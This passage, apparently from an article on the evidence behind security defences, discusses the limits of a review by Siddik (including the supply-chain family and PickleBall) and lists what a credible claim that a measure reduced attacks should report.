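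The review shows a shortage of tests, not that the defences fail. The search wasn't exhaustive, and Siddik alone chose and classified the sources, so another reviewer might have classified some differently. For example, Siddik's table shows no direct preventive evidence for the supply-chain family, even though that family includes PickleBall, which did well in its own test. That test concerned stored files, so it doesn't contradict Siddik's conclusion about systems at run time.

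### What a credible claim should state

Anyone who claims that a measure reduced attacks should state:

- exactly what the measure was, when it started and what share of systems had it
- the outcome, with the raw counts before and after as well as the percentage
- who or what served as the comparison, and how the two groups differed at the start
- what else changed at the same time, including other controls and the ability to detect incidents
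- why the measure started when it did, especially if it followed a bad year
- a confidence interval, calculated from independent attacks and not from every infected machine
- whether the effect is for the measure alone or on top of other defences
- for tests, where the attacks came from and whether the attackers could adapt
- who paid for the study, and whether they sell the measure
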